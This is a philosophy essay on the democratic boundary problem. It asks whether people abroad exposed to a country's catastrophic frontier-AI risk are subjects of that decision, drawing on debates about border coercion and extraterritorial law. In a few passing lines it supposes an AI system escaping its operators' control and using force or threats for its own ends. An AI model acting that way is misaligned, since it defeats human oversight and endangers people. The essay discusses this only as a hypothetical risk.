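# Does exposure to another country's catastrophic AI risk amount to being ruled?

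## The question, the principles and a running example

Democracy is usually defined as rule by the people, which leaves open who the people are. Political philosophers call the people entitled to take part in a democratic decision the *demos*, and the question of who should belong to it for a given decision the *boundary problem*. The problem used to come up mostly over whether to include women, the poor, resident foreigners and citizens living abroad. It now also comes up when one country's decision can harm people in another, such as a decision to carry out a nuclear test or build a reactor near a border.

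AI development raises this question again. A handful of firms, most of them in the United States and China, build *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many researchers think such systems could cause a catastrophe far beyond the firms' home countries. Most people exposed to that risk are *outsiders*, who are neither citizens of the state that decides on it nor members of the firm, and who have no vote, office or lawsuit with which to influence the decision. Does this exposure amount to being ruled, or does the decision only affect outsiders, however gravely, as a foreign tariff affects a farmer?

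The answer matters because many philosophers deny that everyone a decision affects has a claim to a say in it, but far fewer deny that people have a claim to a say in the power that rules them. David Miller, in Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), rejects the first claim as a general rule but is sympathetic to the second. A government's laws shape the lives of the people who live under them, which brings a risk of domination, and a vote gives them some protection. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, is more critical of the first claim but still grants that political decisions threaten the autonomy of those who live under them. Stilz's remedy is institutions that people can endorse as their own, which need not involve voting. So if exposure to catastrophic risk is a form of subjection, an outsider's claim rests on a premise that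 these critics already accept. If it is only a way of being affected, they can reply that the deciders should take outsiders into account but need not give them a say.

### Why nobody can vote on who votes

A vote cannot settle who is entitled to vote, because someone must first decide who takes part in it. Suppose a town has to decide whether the villages downstream should have a vote on a new dam. If only townspeople decide, the villages can complain that they had no say in their own exclusion. If the villages take part, the town can complain that they helped vote themselves in. An earlier ballot on who may take part would raise the same problem, and so would every ballot before that, so at some point somebody has to fix the electorate without a vote.

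Real constitutions face this problem too. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) gives the example of whose approval should count for a settlement of the conflict in Northern Ireland. In 1998 voters in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement in separate referendums, while voters in Great Britain had no ballot on it. The British and Irish governments had decided beforehand who would vote. One can defend their choice, but not on the grounds that it was made by a vote.

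Some philosophers conclude that the problem has no principled solution. Miller thinks it has one, or at least that people can make progress by splitting the problem into three questions: who takes part in deciding, where and to whom the decisions apply, and which subjects the body may decide. Oxford City Council can decide about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services there, and nobody thinks this limit makes the council undemocratic. The split is useful for AI because it shows that when a state decides something it should not decide alone, giving more people a vote is only one possible remedy. Another is to remove the state's power to decide the matter.

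### Affected, or subject?

Most answers to the boundary problem start from one of two principles. The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects in a relevant way has a claim to a say in it. The idea goes back at least to Roman law. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, quote the maxim from Justinian's code that what touches all needs the approval of all. The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern wording in 1970. He thought it was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he worried about a remark by a friend in Latin America, who had said half seriously that his people should vote in US elections because those elections affected his country.

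Dahl had governments in mind, but the all-affected principle can also apply to other actors. Fung and Gray apply it to a billionaire in a Neal Stephenson novel who sets out to cool the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from Texas. Under the principle, everyone in the world should have a say in the project, whether or not Texas objects.

The philosopher Robert Goodin pushed the principle much further in 2007. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz 2015) sets out the reasoning, roughly as follows. A council has money for one road and can build it in the north or in the south. If only the people the decision actually affects may vote, then northerners should vote if the road goes north and southerners if it goes south, so nobody can draw up the electoral roll until the vote is over. The roll therefore has to include everyone the decision could affect, under any option.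 But the money could also go to a school, or to a clinic on another continent, so any person anywhere has a possible interest in it. Goodin accepts that in principle the rule gives "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

Goodin concedes that nobody could run such a system and asks for the nearest workable approximation. Lagerspetz has a good reply. People hoped to use the all-affected principle to draw boundaries between electorates. Goodin's version provides none, so any boundaries in the workable approximation must come from some other principle.

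Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, tries to save the principle by narrowing it. Only effects on a person's self-development and self-determination count, and larger effects give a person a stronger claim to a say. People can have that say without a vote, through standing in court, a place in a public consultation, or an advocacy group that speaks for them. This removes the absurdity, but even this modest version covers death in a catastrophe, because death ends self-development. Almost anyone who accepts the all-affected principle in some form will therefore include the people exposed to catastrophic AI risk. The exception might be a version limited to *likely* effects, which is how Lagerspetz words the principle before criticising it, since a catastrophe can be terrible but unlikely.

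The more serious doubt is whether being affected by a decision entitles anybody to a say in it. Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice matters enormously to all four, but none of them should get a vote on it. Stilz adds the 35,315 applicants whom Harvard University turned down in 2016. They outnumbered its students and staff, so with a vote on admissions they would presumably have admitted themselves. Miller mentions the employees of firms that bid for a government contract. All these people can demand fair treatment, but not a say in the decision.

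Such examples are weaker than they look when applied to catastrophic AI risk. The woman has a right to turn down a suitor, and Harvard has a right to turn down an applicant, but hardly anyone thinks a company has a similar right to gamble with strangers' lives. Stilz would agree, since on that view the right to decide alone stops where it would impose significant harm on outsiders. But this limit only gives an outsider a claim about the *content* of the decision, namely that it should not wrongly endanger her. A benevolent king could fully honour that claim without giving her any say in the decision.

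The rival *all-subjected principle* holds that everyone who is subject to a decision, or to the power behind it, has a claim to a say in it. Olympe de Gouges relied on it during the French Revolution when she argued that women should be able to enter the legislature, since they could be sent to the scaffold. Its defenders expect it to be narrower than the all-affected principle and to pick out roughly the people who already vote, but they may be too optimistic. Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius, also in Bowman's collection, argue that it fits existing practice badly, partly because states pass laws that bind people abroad. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that either principle can settle in general who should decide what, because the answer depends on the practice in question and the values it serves.

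Being subject to a country's laws and being affected by what happens there can each occur without the other. Lagerspetz, who describes himself as a middle-aged academic with very little property, says that Finnish law contains many duties he is in no position to obey or break. These duties bind him but make almost no difference to his life. A person exposed to another country's catastrophe may have everything at stake even though that country's laws don't bind her.

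### Three readings of "subject"

Whether such a person is also subject to the decision depends on what "subject" means. On the *legal reading*, a person is subject to a decision if it legally binds them or claims authority over them. Goodin and Arrhenius, in Bowman's collection, start with a simple test of whether you would be liable to prosecution if you broke the law in question. Most people meet that test for the laws of the country they live in, but for only a few laws of any other country.

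On the *coercive reading*, a person is subject to a decision if it exposes them to force or threats of force. Enforcement matters more here than the rule itself. A state can also use force against people who owe it no obedience. Arash Abizadeh, for example, argues that border controls coerce foreigners.

The *power reading* drops both conditions. On this reading, a person is subject to whoever holds decisive power over their basic situation, with or without law. A man with a private army who controls a town's only well rules the town in this sense, even if he has never given an order.

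The power reading is the most promising of the three for the outsider. It answers Warren's complaint that the all-subjected principle in its usual form covers only the laws and policies that states enforce, when much of what now governs people's prospects comes from elsewhere. But it is also the easiest to stretch until it means nothing. Stilz asks what about government decisions threatens people's autonomy, and lists legal obligations, coercive enforcement and causal impact. If causal impact is enough, being subjected just means being affected, and Nozick's suitors are a counterexample again, because the woman has a large impact on four men but rules none of them. So the power reading must also require that the holder can use the power or not, as they please, and that the power bears on something as basic as the other person's safety. These requirements bring it close to *domination*, which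 is exposure to another agent's power to interfere with one's choices where one does not control that power. Whether putting someone at risk counts as interfering with their choices is a separate, hard question.

### A woman in Nairobi

Suppose a company in California starts a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model, and the run carries some chance of a catastrophe that would reach Kenya. A woman in Nairobi owns no shares in the company and cannot vote in California or in any US election. Her own government did not approve the run. She has never used the company's products, so she cannot take her business elsewhere.

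Two kinds of catastrophe are relevant. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. The other is misuse for mass harm, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers both. It is an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published in February with the backing of a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report does not treat the danger as settled. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the real-world risk from weapons, because such weapons remain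 hard to produce.

The question about subjection is therefore conditional. *If* the risk is real, is exposure to it subjection? Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero can still answer that, just as someone who is sure a dam will hold can have a view on whose consent the builders needed.

Some arithmetic gives the size of the mismatch between those who could control the run and those who would die. The world has about 8.3 billion people, and the United States about 345 million, or 4.2% of them. That leaves 7.955 billion elsewhere. Let *p* be the chance that the run causes a catastrophe and *f* the fraction of humanity that the catastrophe would kill, and suppose that it would strike everyone equally. Expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability) are then *p* × *f* × 8.3 billion worldwide and *p* × *f* × 7.955 billion outside the United States. In the ratio of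 the two, *p* and *f* cancel:

7.955 / 8.3 ≈ 0.96

If everyone is equally likely to die, about 96% of the expected deaths fall outside the United States, whatever the chance of catastrophe. With a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, expected deaths come to 830,000, including 34,500 in the United States and roughly 5,800 in Kenya. A real catastrophe would not affect all countries equally, but the result is fairly robust. If Americans were twice as likely to die as everybody else, 92% of the expected deaths would still be outside the country. A pandemic that killed the largest share of people where hospitals are scarce would push the figure above 96%.

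A government that counted only its own citizens' deaths would, for the same benefit, accept a risk about 24 times as large as a government that counted everyone's. That is a strong reason to want someone to represent the other 96%, but a less obvious reason to give them the vote, since they would outnumber Americans by 23 to one. Lagerspetz worries about this sort of electorate, in which people with little at stake can outvote those whom a decision mainly concerns. Any say for outsiders would have to be limited to decisions about the risk itself.

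None of this arithmetic is evidence of subjection, though. It is a count of the affected. An asteroid on course for the Earth would give the same 96%, and an asteroid rules nobody. The training run differs in that people decide on it, and the issue is whether their deciding puts them in the position of rulers. The nine cases, which run from border controls and nuclear tests to AI companies, give different answers, and four questions help to locate the differences:

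1. **Does anyone claim authority over the outsider?** A state that makes it a crime for foreigners to do something abroad plainly claims it. The Californian company has never told the woman in Nairobi to do anything.
2. **Does anyone coerce the outsider?** Threats normally come with a demand: pay, stay out, stop. A training run puts her in danger and demands nothing.
3. **Does someone hold power over the outsider that the outsider does not control?** The company can start the run, change it or call it off, and the US government could probably stop it. She can do none of these things.
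4. **Can the outsider leave?** An employee can resign, and a resident can sometimes emigrate at a bearable cost. If the catastrophe would reach everywhere, she would be no safer in Oslo than in Nairobi.

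## Border controls and whether they coerce foreigners

Almost every state claims the right to decide alone which foreigners may enter. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that anyone who believes in democracy must reject this claim. If he is right, people can be entitled to a say in a country's decisions even if they have never been there, because that country uses force against them or is prepared to. The woman in Nairobi would then only need to show that a training run coerces her too.

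### From autonomy to a say for foreigners

The argument starts from personal autonomy, a person's control over the course of her own life. Abizadeh follows the philosopher Joseph Raz, who set three conditions for autonomy: the mental capacities to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence, meaning that nobody subjects her to their will through coercion or manipulation.

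Coercion can damage a person's mental capacities, options or independence, but it always damages her independence because it subjects her to someone else's will. A threat need not dull her mind, and she may have plenty of options left after losing one. A slave whose master lets her do nearly everything she wants but will punish her if she leaves may have many good options, yet she is not autonomous. For the same reason, Abizadeh thinks it matters whether someone intentionally removes an option or a natural disaster that nobody could have prevented does.

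Since coercion always invades autonomy, a state must either stop coercing people or justify the coercion to them in a way that respects their autonomy. Liberals and democrats, as Abizadeh uses the words, disagree about what such a justification requires. Liberals ask for a *hypothetical* justification, which means that the law could be justified to everybody as free and equal persons, whether or not anyone consults them. Democrats ask for an *actual* justification, in which the people subject to the law take part, so a benevolent king can satisfy the liberals but not the democrats.

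The argument rests on two premises. A state must democratically justify its coercive power to all the people over whom it exercises that power, and its border regime exercises coercive power over foreigners as well as citizens. So the state must justify the regime to foreigners too, and they must have a real part in deciding on it. The argument does not rely on the all-affected principle, because the foreigner's claim comes from being coerced, through police dogs, electric wire and deportations, regardless of how much entry would have improved her life.

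Abizadeh thinks the objection that a democracy answers only to its own people assumes what it has to prove. He argues that no vote can settle who the people are, and that deciding who is a member exercises power over those who are excluded. A state that consults only its members about membership is therefore using foreigners' exclusion to justify not asking them about it.

In practice, this conclusion would still allow countries to have borders, as Ontario and Manitoba do. Citizens and foreigners might control them jointly, or a global democratic body might delegate control to each state. Not everyone would get an equal vote. Foreigners who have little use for entry would get the weakest say, those who need it to have any decent options a much stronger one, and citizens perhaps the strongest of all. This looks like an indirect return to the all-affected principle, as one of Abizadeh's readers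 complained. Abizadeh answers that coercion gives a person a claim to a say, and her stakes settle only how much say she gets. The argument therefore gives no say to someone who has everything at stake but whom nobody coerces.

### Acts and threats

The premise that border regimes coerce foreigners needs the most defence, because most of the world's people never go near the US border. Abizadeh distinguishes successfully coercing someone from subjecting her to coercion. A prisoner who breaks the locks and escapes was subject to coercion, although it failed. A prisoner who likes prison and would stay anyway is also subject to coercion.

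A state can subject people to coercion in two ways. One is a *coercive act*, which removes an option directly, as when a guard holds someone back at the border. A coercive act is an intentional act, or an effective authorisation of future acts, that normally deprives a person in advance of the possibility of doing something she otherwise could have done. Using physical force on her body, or restricting the space in which it can move, is enough to make the act coercive, though other methods might qualify.

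A *coercive threat* works through the person's own decisions. If P threatens Q, then:

1. P tells Q that P intends to bring about some outcome if Q does a certain thing.
2. Q believes that doing it and suffering the outcome would be worse for her than doing neither.
3. P makes the threat because P believes it gives Q a reason to hold back.
4. Q believes that P can carry out the threat and will.

If the outcome involves physical force against Q, these conditions are enough to subject her to coercion. P *successfully* coerces her only if she also holds back, partly to avoid the outcome.

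By this test, four groups of Mexicans and Zambians are subject to US border coercion: those whom guards physically stop, those who stay away for fear of punishment, those who succeed in crossing illegally, and those who never thought of going. Including the last group is surprising, but Abizadeh compares them to people who have never wanted to kill anybody and are still subject to the law against murder.

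### Closing one option or leaving only one

In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, Miller (2010) answers Abizadeh by distinguishing coercion from prevention. Coercion forces a person into a fairly specific course of action, while prevention closes one course and leaves the others open. Miller argues that prevention needs some justification because it restricts freedom, but that the person can still lead an autonomous life and gains no democratic rights from being prevented.

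Nguyen (2014), in *The Debate of Immigration*, discusses Miller's examples. A mugger with a knife coerces his victim by leaving him only one tolerable option. When Peter invites Jane to a Thai restaurant, she says she will have dinner with him only if he picks another kind. She has ruled out one option, but he has plenty of other restaurants to choose from, and his independence seems intact. In a third example, a householder keeps his door shut against an obnoxious neighbour and warns that he will call the police. If the neighbour gets in and the police drag him out, they coerce him. Until then he faces only *hypothetical coercion*, meaning force he would expose himself to if he took one particular course.

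Miller sees border control the same way. Guards who handcuff a migrant and put her on a plane coerce her, but he considers the exclusion they enforce to be prevention. To isolate the exclusion, he imagines a state with a barrier that nobody can cross without permission, and asks whether it coerces the people who arrive and find their path blocked. He allows that prevention comes closer to coercion as it rules out more alternatives, and he makes an exception for prevention that leaves a person without an adequate range of options.

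Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, replies that Miller's distinction would exempt a huge part of the law from democratic control. Canada punishes murder with life imprisonment, but the prohibition closes only one option, so by Miller's test it coerces nobody and the state would owe nobody a democratic say in it. The same goes for trespass law and most other prohibitions.

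He traces the mistake to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had argued that a known and avoidable penalty does not coerce. That argument confuses a threat with the force that carries it out. Someone who obeys the law stays out of prison, but the threat has already worked on her. Miller himself had made this criticism of Hayek in a 1989 book, using a preventive law as his example. Now suppose Jane will kill Peter if he eats at the Thai restaurant. He has as many other restaurants to choose from as before, but surely she now coerces him.

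Miller also gives the example of a Scottish landowner who threatens to have anyone shot who sets foot on his remote island, where almost nobody wants to go. Abizadeh responds that almost nobody wants to commit murder either. And if threats coerced only people who wanted to do the forbidden thing, a servant could free herself from her master by ceasing to want to leave.

I think most readers will side with Abizadeh about threats, and they should. His argument about the householder is weaker. He says the householder owes the neighbour no democratic justification for the locked door, because the law of trespass is made democratically. That works for the neighbour, who can vote on trespass law. But Miller's house stands for a state, and the dispute is about whether outsiders need a vote on the state's border controls. Nguyen complains, with some justice, that Abizadeh never directly answers the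 point about prevention here.

Miller has since put more weight on a different objection, which he makes in *Controlling Immigration in the Name of Self-Determination*. He imagines a women-only sports club where a few prurient men keep getting in and security guards sometimes throw them out by force. The guards coerce these men, but it would be absurd to give the men a say in the club's policies. Miller concludes that people who are coerced need not belong to the demos that authorises the coercion. Wellman (2011), in *The Democratic Case for Open Borders*, also questions whether coercion is legitimate only if everyone subject to it has democratic control over it. But the club example doesn't fully support Miller's conclusion, because although the men have no vote in the club, they can vote as citizens on the laws that let its guards use force. Foreigners at a border have no vote at either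 level. By the same reasoning, outsiders exposed to AI risk would not need seats on a company's board, but could have a say in the rules under which it operates.

A better defence of Miller's position is that a resident lives under thousands of a state's laws and a foreigner under very few. Perhaps people are owed a vote because of the whole body of law they live under. This would explain why citizens should control the law against murder, even though it removes only one option, and why a Zambian need not control the US border. Miglino (2021), in *A Proposed Solution to the Democratic Boundary Problem*, counts Miller among the philosophers who think only pervasive and frequent coercion entitles people to a vote.

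Miglino himself disagrees. He accepts that the number of laws counts for something, but thinks it matters more how important the restricted freedom is and how long the restriction lasts. Speed limits bind drivers for decades, but driving fast matters to few people's life plans. A tourist in a country that punishes smoking with ten years in prison loses a freedom for only a few days. Border law, by contrast, places a lasting restriction on movement, which matters to most life plans. Miglino also rejects Miller's reply that would-be migrants still have other places to go, because autonomy requires freedom from another's will as well as options.

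The political theorist Edward Hall objects in *Dangerous Daydreams* (2024), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that Miller's barrier has little in common with real border control, which works through detention, interception at sea and payments to poorer countries to police the route. Mendoza, in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, cites a 1994 US strategy called "prevention through deterrence", which aimed to make unauthorised crossing so hard and dangerous that people would not try. At least 3,218 migrants died trying to cross in roughly the first decade. On Mendoza's reading, Miller would have to class the strategy as prevention, because the migrants could have stayed at home.

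### How far a border law reaches

James, in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* (2021), thinks Abizadeh wins the argument about what coercion is, but doubts that border coercion reaches everyone on Earth. He imagines two masters, each with a servant who is subject to her own master, however happy she is. If one servant ran away and asked the other master for a place, he would coerce her if he drove her off, but it does not follow that he had been coercing her all along. James also cycles past a maximum-security prison in his town. The guards would search him if he tried to go in, but he does not think the prison coerces him as he rides by. Similarly, he thinks US border law coerces a Zambian only once she takes steps to go there, such as applying for a visa.

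His other example is less convincing. A Canadian woman who can legally have an abortion in Ontario is not subject to Colombia's abortion law, which was punitive when James wrote, unless she travels there. Abizadeh had already dealt with a similar case, a Nigerian law against gay sex. That law addresses people in Nigeria, whereas a border law addresses people outside the country because its purpose is to keep some of them out. (Laws that claim universal jurisdiction also address people abroad, but Abizadeh considers them rare.) The cyclist example is harder to answer because the prison's entry rules do address people outside.

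James would also limit who can claim a vote. A state owes democratic legitimation only to people who are *involuntarily* and *indefinitely* subject to its coercion. French people who want cheap beach houses in Côte d'Ivoire have good options at home and choose to submit to Ivorian border law, so Côte d'Ivoire owes them little explanation if it turns them away. Jewish refugees from the Nazis on the *St. Louis*, which Cuba and the United States turned away, had no such choice. A state owes people in their position a strong justification, but while their subjection is temporary, the justification can be hypothetical and liberal rather than democratic. Long-term residents get a vote because they cannot easily leave and the coercion never stops. James argues that voting suits this kind of power because people can vote repeatedly, whereas they consent at the border only once.

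He also doubts that freedom from coercion is the right starting point. Following the philosopher Allen Buchanan, he holds that a state earns the right to use force by protecting human rights and justice, and that nobody needs a global demos until there is a global state for it to control.

### A training run gives no orders

The woman in Nairobi meets James's two conditions better than most migrants do. She did nothing to bring the risk on herself, and it will last as long as companies keep training dangerous systems. She would also do well on Miglino's tests, since every life plan depends on staying alive. But James and Miglino distinguish among people who are already coerced, and it is not clear that anyone coerces her.

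Nobody threatens the stranger in Kenya, since the Californian company demands nothing of her. Danger can serve as a threat, as it did when the US government wanted the border crossing to be dangerous so that migrants would stay at home. But the company has no use for the danger to her and would presumably be glad to be rid of it.

A coercive act is more promising, because it requires no communication. Abizadeh gives the example of a secret directive that authorises a standing force to act against someone, which coerces her even if she never hears of it. So the company's silence does not rule out coercion. Its lack of intent to harm may not rule it out either, because the definition, read literally, requires an intentional act, and starting a training run is one. The difficulty is that the definition also concerns the act's *normal effect*. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand,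 the normal effect of a run is a new model, and on average 999 runs in 1,000 take no option away from anybody.

One could answer that the relevant act is the policy of training one model after another. If every run carries the same independent risk of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* runs is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which passes one half at the 693rd run. A company that planned this many runs would have a policy under which catastrophe is more likely than not. But now the company coerces her or does not, depending on how many runs one chooses to count as a single act. That seems a strange thing for it to depend on, and a definition designed for guards and walls gives no guidance on how to choose.

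Even a catastrophe that was certain to happen would fit the definition of coercion badly. Abizadeh objects to threats of force because they threaten to use a person's body for purposes that are not her own, and the company has no purpose for the foreigner's body. Any coercer would also be someone or something other than the company, whose initial decision she wanted a say in. If someone misuses a model to make and release a pathogen, the killer, not the company, commits an intentional act whose normal effect is to end lives, which should be coercive on any view. If the company loses control of its system, the system might use force or threats for ends of its own. She would then be subject to the system, which by assumption no longer does what the company wants.

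The woman's loss of options might count as coercion on some theories, even with no command and no force aimed at her. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and the Importance of the Coercer*, separates theories that focus mainly on what the coercer does from theories that focus almost entirely on the other person's situation. The company uses none of the usual tools of coercion, but a catastrophe would leave the woman with no options. The asteroid would also leave her with none, so a theory that considered only her situation could not distinguish the asteroid from a ruler.

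"Freedom" better describes what she would lose. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, describes a view, going back to Thomas Hobbes, that liberty requires only the absence of physical prevention. A catastrophe that killed her would end her liberty in this sense without anyone giving her an order. This gives her a grave complaint against the company, but not yet one about being ruled.

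Miller's distinction seems to hurt her case because the company forces her into no particular course, but his exception for prevention that leaves no adequate options might help her. A Zambian whom the United States turns away can stay in Zambia or try Canada, while a catastrophe closes every option at once. As Abizadeh reports it, the exception still applies only to prohibitions and threats, and she faces neither. But if the point is that people need enough options to lead their own lives, it is hard to see why it should matter whether someone closed those options by decree or through recklessness.

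The harder problem is that she has all her options before the catastrophe and may be dead afterwards, so her claim has to rest on the *chance* of losing them all. Suppose she has a hundred equally good options and a border closes one of them for certain. A run with a one in 1,000 chance of killing a tenth of humanity gives her a one in 10,000 chance of losing all hundred. On average, the border removes one option and the run removes a hundredth of one, so by this measure the border is a hundred times worse.

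Miller would not compare the average number of options, since he asks whether she has enough, and the border leaves her with 99. The training run also leaves her with enough unless it goes wrong. Before anything goes wrong, then, his exception covers her only if having enough options means having them securely, and his distinction does not establish that. Republican philosophers, who object to domination even where nobody interferes, could supply that condition, but the argument would then no longer depend on coercion.

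None of these difficulties arises when a state uses its lead in AI to threaten another. Suppose a government has systems that can shut down Kenya's power grid, and tells Kenya to hand over control of its ports or lose its electricity. The government has stated its threat and its condition, Kenyans believe it, and it intends the threat to change what they do. Abizadeh's account covers this case even though a blackout is not quite physical force against anyone's body, because he also counts threats that would leave people without an adequate range of options. Miller would agree that this is coercion, because the demand, like the mugger's, leaves only one tolerable option. Kenyans would still have been subject to coercion if Kenya refused and the government backed down.

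The same government could also threaten to start a training run unless the Kenyans hand over the ports. Even if this were the run that the Californian company has planned, with the same odds of catastrophe, the demand alone would make it coercion. But the demand probably doesn't make the Kenyans' position worse, since they can avoid the risk by giving up the ports. The woman in Nairobi has no such option, because nobody has demanded anything of her. The coercive reading leaves her out even though she has less control over her own safety than the people it covers.

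## Laws that bind people abroad

A state can also rule people by passing a law that applies to them. If some laws apply to people who have never been to the country, foreigners can be subjects on the legal reading, and the woman in Nairobi might be one of them.

Some laws bind people abroad through *universal jurisdiction*, a state's claim that it may prosecute certain crimes no matter who commits them or where. According to Beckman's *The Boundaries of Democracy* (2023), all states claim it over piracy, and many claim it over slavery, torture, genocide and war crimes.

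The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign companies through trade. Article 2(1)(a) covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so a Californian company that sells its model in France has duties under EU law. Article 2(1)(c) adds foreign firms whose AI systems produce output that people use in the EU. Since August 2025, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate the models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

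### Would worldwide laws give everyone a vote?

Whether such laws entitle foreigners to a say depends on how one words the all-subjected principle. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, separates three versions. Each holds that a person should be entitled to take part in a democratic decision if and only if she meets a condition:

1. the decision legally binds her;
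2. the state that implements the decision exposes her to coercion;
3. the state that makes the decision is one to whose decisions she is normally subject.

Because of the "only if", each version also excludes everyone who fails its condition. The third version considers a person's whole relation to a state rather than single decisions, and "subject" in it can be defined in terms of law or coercion. Some philosophers like it because it handles the case of tourists, whom the first version seems to let vote in any election held during their holiday.

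Goodin uses universal jurisdiction to attack the first version. If a law against piracy binds everyone in the world, everyone should have a vote on it. The principle would then be no narrower than the all-affected principle. In a chapter that Fung and Gray (2024) published in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, Goodin adds laws against planning terrorist attacks abroad and against counterfeiting a state's currency abroad, and says that foreigners should have a vote "at least on those laws". A Kenyan might then get a vote on the US law against forging dollars but not on who becomes president.

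Andrić accepts that foreigners should have this say, but denies that it counts against the principle. A state that makes laws for foreigners without giving them a say governs people who take no part in governing, which is what a democrat should object to. The state can easily avoid this by not making such laws. Under Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, it could not avoid the problem that way, since even a state that passed no laws would owe the whole world a vote because of the laws it could have passed. Andrić adds that a state may sometimes be right to prosecute foreign torturers without consulting the world, because democracy is one ideal among several and is outweighed in that case.

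This is a good answer to Goodin, but under this principle a state can avoid owing outsiders a say by leaving them out of its laws, even if it goes on endangering them.

Other philosophers deny that a law with worldwide wording binds the whole world. Abizadeh, as Beckman reports, tests whether a law binds people by asking whether it would make sense to reward them for complying. If Sweden's law against murder applied everywhere, billions of people who have never thought about Sweden would be complying with it today, and it would be absurd to owe each of them a reward. Abizadeh therefore reads ordinary domestic laws narrowly, as requirements only on people within the state's jurisdiction. *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle* (Inoue 2023) rejects this solution and counts a person as subjected if they meet either of two conditions, one based on the narrow reading and the other on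 a qualified version of the wide reading.

Beckman also finds the test unconvincing, because states rarely reward people for obeying the law. He argues instead that a legal system claims the *exclusive* right to direct the people under it, meaning that its rules are supposed to settle what they should do, whatever anyone else's rules say. Almost two hundred legal systems cannot all have that relation to the same person. Beckman therefore asks whose institutions can actually determine a person's legal position, and the answer is nearly always those of the state she is in.

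He illustrates this with Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. In 1998 Spain, claiming universal jurisdiction, issued a warrant for his arrest while he was in London. British police arrested him, but British courts decided whether the Spanish request was valid in the United Kingdom, and the British government eventually released him on health grounds. Spain could enforce its law against Pinochet only as far as British institutions allowed. But British police would not have arrested him without the Spanish warrant, which suggests that a state's power over someone abroad can extend further than its authority in Beckman's sense.

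### A borrowed traffic code

Andrić defends the legal reading against Goodin but rejects it for another reason. Suppose a country called Bureaucracia has a detailed traffic code. Its neighbour, Lazyland, admires the code and doesn't want to write its own, so it passes a one-line law making Bureaucracia's code valid in Lazyland. Bureaucracia now plans to add a highway speed limit. The Lazylanders hate the idea and want to vote against it.

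Lazyland copies Bureaucracia's legal code, so a speed limit passed in Bureaucracia would legally bind Lazylanders, and the legal reading would give them a vote there. That seems wrong, because Lazyland chose to copy the code and can stop. Andrić writes, "The Bureaucracians do not presume to govern the Lazylanders." He compares Lazyland to a man who resolves to copy all of another man's purchases. If the other man wants a red hat, he need not consult the copier, who would prefer a blue one.

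One could object that only Lazyland's one-line law binds the Lazylanders, and that the foreign code is merely a guide to what that law means. Andrić answers that any lawyer in Lazyland would call the code itself valid law there. Limiting the legal reading to laws that bind people directly would exclude too much. It would leave out a judge's sentence, which binds a prisoner only because another law gives the judge power to pass it. Yet in a democracy such sentences need a chain of authorisation that goes back to the people.

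A cleverer reply is that the Lazylanders have already had their say, because they authorised the Bureaucracians much as citizens authorise judges. But judges apply existing law and are accountable for how they do it. The Bureaucracians would make new law for Lazyland without having stood for election there or owing its people any duty.

Andrić then changes the story to test the coercive version. The two countries agree that Bureaucracian police will patrol Lazyland's highways and fine speeding drivers. Bureaucracia now coerces the Lazylanders under its own code, but they still seem to have no claim to vote there, because they invited the police.

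The third version gets both cases right, because Lazylanders are not *normally* subject to Bureaucracia. But it fails if Bureaucracia imposes its code on Lazyland uninvited and sends police to enforce it. Lazylanders would then plainly be under foreign rule, at least on the roads, and it would be strange to deny them a say because Bureaucracia doesn't govern the rest of their lives. The third version can also include too many people. If a federal law exempts one member state, that state's citizens are still normally subject to federal law, but Andrić argues that they should have no vote on the law that exempts them.

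Andrić concludes that there are strong reasons to reject the principle unless someone finds a better version, though he has since defended it in Bowman's collection on the grounds that democracy and self-government are linked by definition. I would draw a more limited conclusion. Lazyland shows that a law can bind people without giving them a claim to a vote. It doesn't show that people can have such a claim when no law binds them, which is what the woman in Nairobi needs. But the reason the Lazylanders have no complaint may help her. They can vote to end the arrangement, which they can't do when the police come uninvited. The important thing seems to be whether people can free themselves from someone else's decisions, and she has no vote that would release her from the training run.

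### The company is a subject and the woman is not

The legal reading gives an odd result when applied to the AI Act. The Act binds the Californian company, so the company is a subject of the EU and has a claim to a say in EU law on AI. (If only human beings can vote, perhaps the claim belongs to its owners or managers.) No law about the training run requires the woman in Nairobi to do anything, so with respect to the run she is subject to nobody and has no claim to a say, even though the company's run might kill her.

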